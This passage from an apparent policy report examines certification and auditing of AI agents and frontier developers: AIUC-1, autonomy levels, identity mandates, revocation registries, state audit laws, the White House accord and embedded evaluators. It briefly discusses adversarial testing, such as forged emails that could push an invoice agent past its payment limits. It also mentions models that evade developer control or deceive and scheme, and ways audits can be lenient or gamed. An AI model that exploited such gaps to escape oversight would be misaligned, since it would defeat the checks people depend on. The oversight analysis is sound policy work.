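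Some of these companies have more than one role. Fieldguide, which makes software for auditors, has certified agents and a platform that supports AIUC-1 audits (Fieldguide, 2026). In Fieldguide's announcement, Schellman's chief executive called the company's tests "some of the most rigorous technical testing we've seen". An audit firm that wants buyers to trust its independence would do better to stay out of vendors' publicity, although this praise does not show that the audit was poor.

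In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, launched a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) says it combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 report, the private audit of a company's controls. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

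The two checks complement each other. For the invoice agent, a SOC 2 audit could establish who can change the payment limit, while an AIUC-1 test could establish whether a forged email can make the agent exceed it. The AICPA already has a system for reviewing accounting firms' work. But combining the checks does not change who chooses and pays the auditor. AIUC also joined in the same year that the AICPA warned about identical SOC 2 reports for different clients.

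### Whether insurance keeps the tester honest

Zeltser is mainly concerned that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated paid their fees.

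AIUC's founders answer that the insurance creates the opposite incentive, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a serious argument, and Underwriters Laboratories started out with a similar incentive. An insurer also has good reason to study faults that many agents share, since one bad model update could produce claims from dozens of policyholders in the same week. Buyers also have some influence. According to KPMG's announcement, the consortium behind the standard includes over 250 security leaders, many of them at companies that might buy agents.

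The strength of the incentive depends on figures that are not in AIUC's filing. If 100 vendors hold certificates but only ten buy policies, a failure at any of the other 90 damages only AIUC's reputation. AIUC also loses less on the ten policies if another insurer or a reinsurer carries most of the risk. A policy pays only for losses that someone notices and claims, so it pays nothing for an underpayment that a supplier never discovers.

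The incentive also works slowly when failures are rare. Suppose that ten insured vendors each have a 2% chance per year of a $10 million claim. The fair premium, before expenses, is $200,000 each. An insurer that underestimated the risk and charged $100,000 would have an 82% chance of having no claims in its first year. During that year it would look profitable and could sell many more certificates.

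Agent Certified, a website about agent certification, reports that ElevenLabs took out the first insurance policy based on AIUC-1 in February 2026, and treats this as evidence that the model works. The policy shows that an insurer was willing to set a price, but only claims can show whether that price was right.

AIUC's filing has no claims or loss data. The FSB asked for case studies, and AIUC submitted none, although it recommended that the FSB include one in which a firm restricted or rejected an agent for lack of evidence. Unless AIUC publishes how many applicants fail, what its quarterly tests find and how many claims it pays, buyers have to take the quality of its tests largely on trust.

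AIUC is fairly open about the limits of its product. It discloses its commercial interest, says certificates should inform a firm's judgment without replacing it, and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create "correlated false confidence".

### Other schemes and standards

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs STAR, a public registry where technology companies can publish self-assessments and third-party certificates. STAR now also lists AIUC-1 certificates. The association is one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so the listing is not an independent endorsement of the standard. Companies have to ask for their certificates to be added, so an agent without an entry may still be certified.

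The US standards institute, NIST, began an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, covering identity, security and how agents work with other systems. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper consisting mostly of questions, such as how a company should identify its agents and what information about each one is essential. On the accompanying page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST describes only a "potential" project and asks for comments on its scope.

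The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk on NIST's next steps in November. None of these documents contains a requirement that an assessor could certify against. NIST does not sell certificates, so its eventual standards could be more neutral than AIUC's, but AIUC had already certified customers while NIST was still consulting.

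In January 2026, Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary framework for agents. It advises companies to limit agents' access, decide when a person must approve an action, and test agents before release, but it does not offer a certificate. In China, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, assesses agent products against specifications that it helps to write.

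Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and classes AI in financial services as high-risk, with compliance due by September 2027. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* interprets this as making checks before deployment compulsory for banks and insurers. The paper proposes a certificate tied to one version of an agent, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. A conditional verdict would suit an invoice agent that handles familiar suppliers well but makes mistakes with new ones.

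Almost anyone can publish a certification standard. Future Proof Intelligence published version 1.0 of its *European AI Agent Certification Standard* (2026) on 17 April and version 2.0 a week later, marked "In force". The official European bodies had only one harmonised standard for the AI Act by October. EU law defines a European standard as one adopted by one of three recognised European standards bodies. Future Proof Intelligence is a private publisher, so following its document creates no presumption that an agent complies with the AI Act. A buyer who receives such a certificate can ask which national accreditation body (each EU member state has only one) has accredited the certifier for that scheme, and then check with that body directly.

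### Autonomy certificates

Certification under AIUC-1 depends mostly on whether an agent has suitable safeguards. Feng and colleagues propose certifying how much an agent does without its user's involvement, on a five-level scale defined by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Example with invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks | A clerk pays the bills and asks the agent to find purchase orders |
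| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and work; the user can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide the day's invoices |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | The agent asks how to treat a disputed credit note |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is blocked or needs consent | The agent pays small bills and asks about those above $10,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision; the user has only a log and an emergency switch | The agent pays every bill |

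To apply, a developer would give the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent operates at the claimed level and no higher. The certifier would run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would be stored with the agent's other data so that people and other agents could read it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government institute, a nonprofit or a company could act as certifier.

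The certificate would lapse after a change to the model, prompts, tools or environment, because such a change could affect how often the agent involves its user. For example, an agent given a tool that can edit a database may need to ask for approval in new situations.

A bank or a customer could learn from the levels how much human checking to expect, but not how good that checking is. An approver who clicks "yes" to everything offers little more protection than an observer, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. One grade for the whole agent can also mislead. The invoice agent, for example, would need separate grades for bills above and below $10,000.

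A more basic problem is that their proposed test could give an agent a low autonomy grade because it is incompetent, even if it acts alone in use. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it does not reach the pass mark, a user gives it more and more help until it does, and the amount of help determines the level. An agent that pays bills without asking and gets many of them wrong would fail the first round. A certifier should instead record what the agent does when nobody offers help, and in particular whether it stops.

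### The invoice agent applies

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor seeks a certificate like AIUC-1's. It would first define the operating scope. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data the audit covers. AIUC did, however, propose a definition to the FSB. A useful scope would name the model version, the instructions, the email reader, the accounting link and the bank link. It would let the 2,000 firms lower the $10,000 limit but not raise it, and exclude any tool that edits suppliers' bank details.

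AIUC's filing includes a hypothetical example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund, and an agent that makes payments can be assessed in the same steps. The vendor shows the auditor the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the payment limits and the records of past tool calls. Independent testers then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The resulting report lists what they found, what the vendor fixed and what risk remains. Each customer, not the assessor, decides whether that risk is acceptable.

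*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a systematic way to write some of the tests. Each rule produces at least one case in which the agent should apply it and one in which it should detect a violation. A rule that contains a number also produces cases just below, at and just above that number. For the payment limit, these would be bills for $9,999.99, $10,000 and $10,000.01. The testers should also add the $50,000 bill split into six.

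The value of a clean result depends on the kind of test. AI Era quotes UiPath's announcement as referring to more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If the invoice agent passed 2,000 tests that resembled ordinary invoices, the rule of three would exclude an error rate above 0.15%, which still allows up to 1,500 wrong payments a month. But test designers choose risk scenarios to be difficult, so the scenarios do not resemble ordinary invoices. They are better evidence about known types of attack than about everyday accuracy. To measure everyday accuracy, the vendor would need a separate sample of real invoices.

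Attacks also differ from ordinary errors because the attacker can keep trying. If one forged email in 1,000 would fool the agent, it would have a 61% chance of resisting all 500 attacks in a test and passing. A fraudster who sent 1,000 such emails to different customers would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The certificate should therefore depend more on the limits outside the model than on the agent's record of resisting attacks.

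AIUC-1 calls for rate limits and transaction caps on tools that an agent uses on its own, but lets the vendor choose the amounts. The earlier examples for the invoice agent were $10,000 per payment, $50,000 per firm per day and an automatic stop after 50 payments. The auditor should check that a program outside the model enforces all three. The certificate should also state the amounts, because a limit of $10 million would also meet the requirement.

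The agent's log should let an investigator reconstruct any payment. AIUC recommends recording the agent's inputs, the documents it retrieved, each tool call and its result, the permissions it used, any human approval and the final outcome. It advises against treating the model's written reasoning as an authoritative record, because it may not match the steps the model took. An auditor could pick 50 payments and try to explain each from the log alone. If the log does not show which purchase order the agent matched to a bill, fraud would be hard to investigate.

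If the AI developer retires the model and the vendor has to move to a new one, AIUC-1 requires a named manager to approve the switch, which is a form of self-certification. AIUC is stricter in its advice to the FSB, where it lists a new model or model version as a material change and recommends reassessing whatever the change affects.

The evidence about the payment limits and the log could carry over if the vendor shows that the new model cannot reach or alter them. The vendor would need new evidence about matching invoices and resisting attacks, because the existing evidence describes the old model. It could collect this in a shadow run, with the old model still making the payments, if the developer gave enough notice.

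Quarterly tests are too infrequent to replace this reassessment. After a change at a random time, the next test would be about 45 days away on average, and the agent would make 1.5 million payments in the meantime. Buyers could also miss the result because, as Zeltser notes, the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser advises them to ask for the latest quarterly results.

The vendor may not know that the model has changed. To detect a change, it could rerun a fixed set of stored invoices every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If a change affected 1% of invoices, a set of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected invoice. Models do not always give the same answer to the same input, so the vendor would first have to measure the normal variation and set the alarm threshold above it.

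### Identity and authorisation

A certificate is useful during a payment only if the bank can tell that the software making the request is the certified agent, acting for a customer who has authorised it. The agent therefore needs its own identifier. If it logs in with an employee's password, the bank cannot distinguish its requests from the employee's, or block the agent without also blocking the employee. AIUC-1 lists a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity only as something a vendor "may" provide.

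The bank also needs proof of who gave permission. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that NIST wants records that trace each action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. NIST plans to adapt existing tools for this, including OAuth, a widely used protocol that lets someone give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

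For the invoice agent, the process could work as follows:

1. A firm's finance director signs a digital mandate. It names the agent, the bank account, the approved suppliers, the $10,000 limit and an expiry date.
2. The agent attaches the mandate to each payment request and signs the request with its own key.
3. The bank checks both signatures and confirms that the payment is within the mandate.
4. The bank checks that the agent's certificate is still valid and covers this type of payment.
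5. The bank stores the result with the payment.

If an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second one should receive a narrower mandate. AIUC-1's optional controls include a rule against agents silently inheriting high permissions from the agents that direct them.

None of these checks can verify that a payment is correct, but the mandate limits the amount and the possible recipients, and records who was responsible. That record matters because a certificate does not normally transfer liability. In the Vietnamese case of the missed sanctions matches, the bank, not the vendor, was legally responsible.

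### Registries, incident reports and revocation

The bank needs somewhere to look up the certificate, such as a public registry listing the agent's version, operating scope, assessor, test date and any conditions. AIUC suggests recording whether a system is approved, conditionally approved, restricted, suspended, retired or due for reassessment. AIUC would make a machine-readable format optional, but the invoice agent makes so many payments that only software could check its status each time.

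The registry would use incident reports to decide when to change that status. AIUC proposes that firms classify each incident by its source, the type of failure, the harm, the detection time and the control that limited the loss. It also wants firms to report near misses, such as a duplicate payment that the daily cap blocked. Five reports of the same unusual behavior on one day would suggest a shared fault.

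Vendors and their customers have reasons not to report failures, since a report could lead to the vendor losing its certificate and could embarrass the customer. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. In return, the FAA waives some penalties for unintentional violations. A registry of agents could similarly treat failures more leniently when the vendor or customer reports them promptly than when someone else discovers them.

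The damage an agent can do after its certificate is revoked depends on how quickly others learn of the revocation. Banks that store a certificate's status to avoid looking it up for every payment may continue to accept a revoked agent until the stored copy expires.

| How long a bank relies on a stored status | Most payments the agent could make after revocation |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 120 |
| 1 hour | 1,400 |
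| 1 day | 33,000 |
| 1 week | 233,000 |

The bank also has to decide what to do if the registry does not respond. It can be stricter than web browsers were, because few suppliers will mind if a bill is paid an hour late. But if every bank refused payments whenever the registry failed, one outage could stop bill payments for all 2,000 firms. A reasonable compromise would be to accept a recent status for a few hours for small payments to familiar suppliers, and to hold everything else.

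A competitor or blackmailer could also abuse fast revocation by filing false reports to have an agent suspended. The registry should therefore verify who is reporting, and at first suspend only the affected type of payment while the assessor investigates.

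## Outside auditors for frontier AI developers, from 2019

An assessor can test the invoice agent but must trust much of what the AI developer reports about the underlying model. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, write their own safety policies and run most of their own tests. Since 2019, researchers have proposed that governments license private assessors to check these companies. Several US states enacted parts of this proposal in 2026.

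### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield set out the proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Clark then worked on policy at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield, a legal scholar, advised OpenAI. They argued that governments cannot hire enough experts or write technical rules quickly enough to keep up with AI, and that self-regulation gives the public too little protection. Their alternative works in four steps:

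1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate.
2. It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, if their methods seem likely to achieve those outcomes.
3. It requires each AI company to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. It checks how the regulators' clients perform, and withdraws the licence of any regulator that falls short.

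These private regulators would choose the detailed requirements as well as audit. If a government allowed one wrong payment in 100,000, one regulator might require the invoice agent's vendor to check a random sample of payments by hand every day, while another might require a separate program to match every bill to a delivery record. The vendor could buy the cheaper service, provided both kept errors within the limit.

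This works only if the government can measure the outcome. It could count wrong payments, but not catastrophes that have yet to happen. If the aim is to prevent AI from helping someone build a biological weapon, the clients of a strict regulator and a careless one might both have clean records for years. The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which requires the expertise it was trying to get from them.

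Private regulators might also compete on leniency. Suppose an assessor has ten clients that pay equal fees, and would lose one of them by honestly reporting a fault. Even if the state withdrew the licence of any assessor it caught hiding a fault, the assessor would expect to earn more by hiding it whenever the chance of getting caught was below 10%. With only two clients, the threshold would be 50%, because an honest report would lose the assessor half its income. There are few frontier developers, so their assessors could easily have only a few clients each.

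The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that reputation keeps financial auditors honest, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for services other than auditing, and fear for its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. Andersen's collapse also left only four large accounting firms. In 2005 US prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, probably in part to avoid losing another. A government with only three or four competent AI assessors would have the same reason to hesitate before prosecuting one.

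*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models such a market. It finds that paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire, because AI companies learn how hard regulators look and adjust, so regulators gain little from better detection. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding payment when a regulator misses something it should have found, which again requires someone to discover what was missed.

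Capture is a related risk. AI companies have the best information about their models and can hire away their assessors, so they may come to influence the rules or the assessors' judgment. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic supported California's 2026 laws on assessors. Their support is weak evidence of capture, since a careful developer has reason to want its rivals checked. But the laws do not require any developer to hire an assessor, so the companies could support them without taking on much of a burden.

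### Public and private assessors

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries. It finds that the best division of work between public and private bodies depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify the company's claims. The danger, sensitivity and costs are all high for advanced AI, so the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs, along with audits of management and security, for which other industries already have methods.

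They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety. This weakens the argument that private assessors can make up for a shortage of government experts, because the government would still need many of its own.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes audits but does not sell them. It has proposed a scale for how much assurance an audit gives, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the scale's four levels. At level 1, assessors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information. The best current audits reach about this level. At level 2, assessors examine the whole company, see more confidential material and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 make it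 progressively harder for a company to deceive its assessors. Level 4 involves continuous checks strong enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty.

AVERI recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The higher levels need methods that do not fully exist yet. Like the Common Criteria's levels, AVERI's levels measure only how thorough the audit was. They would still help buyers, because the auditors behind two reports labeled "independent audits" may have had very different amounts of access.

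### Illinois's yearly audits

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The duty applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

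The law requires an audit of the company's compliance, although DLA Piper's headline refers to audits of AI models. Each developer must publish and follow a framework, a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has complied with this part of the law, assesses its internal controls and the authority of the senior staff in charge, and recommends improvements. The report does not have to include a test of any model.

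The auditor mostly verifies compliance with requirements that the developer wrote. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to spend two weeks testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it runs the tests for two weeks, the auditor can report full compliance even if a proper test would take two months. The auditor could recommend a longer test, but DLA Piper's account mentions no duty for the developer to follow that recommendation.

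The invoice agent's vendor would also learn very little about wrong payments from the audits. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, which the Illinois law closely resembles, counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers only certain types of incident, such as a model helping with weapons or evading its developer's control, and paying the wrong supplier isn't one of them.

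The redaction rules are the law's main weakness. The developer may remove whatever it considers necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It then sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary. The published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as these concerns allow.

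DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. An official reading a redacted paragraph therefore cannot tell whether it contains a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. The attorney general might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue. It would be simpler for the auditor to send the full report to the state in confidence and for the developer to redact only the public copy.

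Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger sum is at most 0.6% of the revenue of any developer large enough to need an audit. The developer hires the auditor, an arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to routinely file false reports. But the law requires the auditor to be independent and suitably experienced, and to have access to all the material it needs. Outside evaluators have usually needed a developer's invitation to get that access.

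### California's designated and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI assessors. One concerns expert assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the other creates a public register of AI auditors.

Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, as the source of the IVO law. The bill changed a great deal on its way through the legislature. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill once had the attorney general authorise private bodies to certify AI models. A developer whose certified model injured someone would have had a defence against a lawsuit. A later version reduced this defence to a presumption, which the injured person could rebut, that the developer had taken reasonable care.

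The final law has no such protection. A court may treat an audit as relevant to a developer's liability, but not as conclusive. Dropping the protection removed developers' strongest incentive to seek an assessment, but it also removed the danger that a lenient certificate would block an injured person's claim.

The final text of the law gives the job of running the scheme to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body. Gizmodo reported that the law creates a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but the final text contains no commission. Earlier versions did, as an announcement from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office shows, and the commission was still in the bill when an Assembly committee considered it in July.

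By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and measures they plan to use. The grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity. A company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. An IVO could still be lenient to win next year's contract. The law does not require the agency to repeat any of an IVO's assessments, so the agency may find lenient ones hard to detect.

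The companion law, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is stricter in one way, because from 1 January 2029 it bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of how often the invoice agent pays the wrong bill would probably not count.

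Registration does not certify competence. Auditors submit their business details, their procedures and the standards they use, and the state publishes this information with a statement that it does not endorse them. They must then follow rules on how they work:

- They may not audit a system or process that they materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who held a relevant job at the client within the past 12 months.
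- Their report must state what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access.
- They must keep the evidence for their conclusions for ten years, and may not punish employees who report violations.

An early version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore sign a favourable report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends. Frontier developers pay very well and skilled auditors are scarce, so this change could matter more than the rules on fees.

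Licensed accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards. If the state agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. This avoids duplicate rules, but the profession has recently warned its members about careless SOC 2 audits.

Under the final text of SB 813, no company has to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be the first step towards more required audits. She also said safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations. OpenAI would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments but described California's laws as a step in the right direction.

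Illinois's audits begin a year before California's register opens, so the first auditors will start work without it.

### Virginia, Connecticut and the federal draft

Virginia's bill originally went further than California's law. In the version summarised in VPAP's *SB384* (2026), the Virginia Information Technologies Agency would have licensed IVOs. Legislators replaced this with a study, and Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) set aside $25,000 for it.

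Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) included in the study some of the questions that other states skipped. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how well a company's safeguards can be judged with current methods, and what a scheme would cost the state. If it favoured a scheme, it also had to assess whether licensing was feasible and whether the technology agency or another body could run it. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

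The technology agency would currently be a doubtful choice. Mirshahi (2026), in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*, describes a separate review that found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing AI risks. An agency with these problems would struggle to judge a private assessor's methods. The Transparency Coalition, which helped legislators with the Illinois and California bills, nevertheless expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

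Connecticut has chosen a pilot, which could provide evidence that the other states lack, particularly if two assessors examined the same company without seeing each other's results. The state would learn what an assessment costs and how often competent assessors disagree. A licensing body needs to know both before it can recognise a bad report.

A federal version, the "Great American AI Act", is a discussion draft from one Republican and one Democratic legislator. According to DLA Piper, the federal government would license and oversee IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. Of the American measures, this is the closest to Clark and Hadfield's proposal because it combines government licensing with mandatory audits. But developers would still choose which licensed IVO to hire, so the system's effectiveness would depend heavily on whether the government checked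 the IVOs' work.

### Government testing before release

Governments also test some models themselves. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. Its British counterpart had similar access, and the two jointly tested models from both companies later that year. The developers took part voluntarily and decided what to do about the results.

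An executive order of 2 June 2026 expanded the government's role. It provides for classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the machine-generated summary of *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. A voluntary framework sets out how the government reviews frontier systems. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published on 9 September, urged the president to release the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

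There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A published test is easier to cheat, as Volkswagen showed, and tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks might also help attackers. But the government could publish the procedure without the questions, so that outsiders could learn which models it reviews, how long before release it receives them, and what happens after a bad result.

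Government testers do not depend on developers' fees and may have access to classified information about threats. Stein and colleagues' findings therefore support using them to test the most dangerous capabilities. But the same government also buys AI for defence and wants American developers to stay ahead of foreign ones. If the procedure and the results are both secret, the public cannot tell whether these aims influenced a review.

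### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later accounts list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

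1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company acts on them.

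The accord creates no legal duty and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might still face a claim for deceiving consumers, as TRUSTe did.

In December the companies agreed to a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene its board committee.

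The White House published these dates on 3 December, which left the companies four weeks to hire an auditor. The hiring deadline is also awkward because the standards for the controls the auditors will assess are not due until a month later. Auditors could help to find gaps in a draft of the standards, but an auditor who helps to write them would later be judging its own work. The companies set no date for finishing the audits.

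Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who is qualified to conduct an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits, including those for AIUC-1, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but her criticism is correct. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a narrow audit could be mistaken for an endorsement of the whole system.

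Desai's remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Established audit firms already have much of the necessary paperwork, so strict accreditation might favour them over small research groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. She accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything. The best arrangement may be a joint team in which accountants check whether staff followed the procedures and technical evaluators test whether the procedures work.

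### Assessors inside the developers

Two signatories had already let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

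| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

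METR's terms at Anthropic appear stronger. Employee-like access lets assessors follow up on problems that nobody thought to include in a contract, such as a discussion among engineers about a test that a model keeps failing, which is harder under a fixed scope. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential" information may also be broad, since most of what happens inside an AI company is confidential, though much depends on how OpenAI uses it. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to a general report on the company's practices but could make a warning about a forthcoming model useless.

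OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with varied expertise, which together are less likely than one to overlook a problem. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive or scheme, while Goodfire and Transluce develop tools for examining how models work internally. Anthropic also hosts other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

METR works inside both companies, which shows how few organisations can do this work. If its confidentiality terms let it use what it learned, it could notice that one company skips a check the other considers essential. It has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it depends on them more for access than for income. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, is a commercial startup in which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic owns a small stake. An auditor would normally disclose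 such a stake.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large American banks. The comparison is fair for access, but bank examiners work for a public regulator that can order changes and penalise a bank, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. A permanent presence also does not ensure that problems are fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they had identified.

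METR has better rights to publish than an Illinois auditor, whose client decides what to redact. But its position is less secure, because Illinois law will require developers to hire an auditor every year, while no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

### Who can stop a release

Assessors matter most when they find something serious just before a planned model release, but existing arrangements give them little power at that point.

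| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can remove the assessor | Can an outsider stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Developer, by hiring another | No |
| California's IVOs and auditors | The client | The client, whatever the result | The client, or the state for misconduct | No |
| Federal testing | Government | Government | Government, though the developer can stop taking part | No, while it remains voluntary |
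| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Developer | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Usually METR's donors | Anthropic | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Depends on each agreement | OpenAI | No |

Illinois forbids a developer to operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer can meet this filing requirement while ignoring an adverse audit. Under the accord, a board committee could press for a delay to a release, but its members are directors of the company releasing the model.

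Regulators can refuse to approve medicines and aircraft, and California can bar driverless cars from a type of road. The argument for a similar power over frontier models is that a warning may come too late once a model is public, particularly if the developer has released its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The argument against is that assessors still lack reliable tests for many of the dangers. A private assessor that could block a product worth billions of dollars would also face far more pressure, including from the developer's competitors, than one that only writes reports.

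Developers could adopt a more modest rule without waiting for better tests. If an assessor objected in writing before a release, the developer would delay it for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, while the board committee prepared a reply that both sides would publish. The developer would still make the final decision, but it could not later claim that nobody had warned it. The assessor would need protection from dismissal during that period.

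A much smaller change, a duty to tell business customers promptly about lapses in safety testing, would help the invoice agent's vendor. Suppose the AI developer altered the hosted model without repeating its own safety tests. An Illinois auditor might find this in the next yearly audit, on average about six months later, and the vendor might then read about it in the redacted report. The agent would have made six million payments by then. Prompt notice would let the vendor lower its payment limits and retest the agent, without giving the auditor any power over the release.
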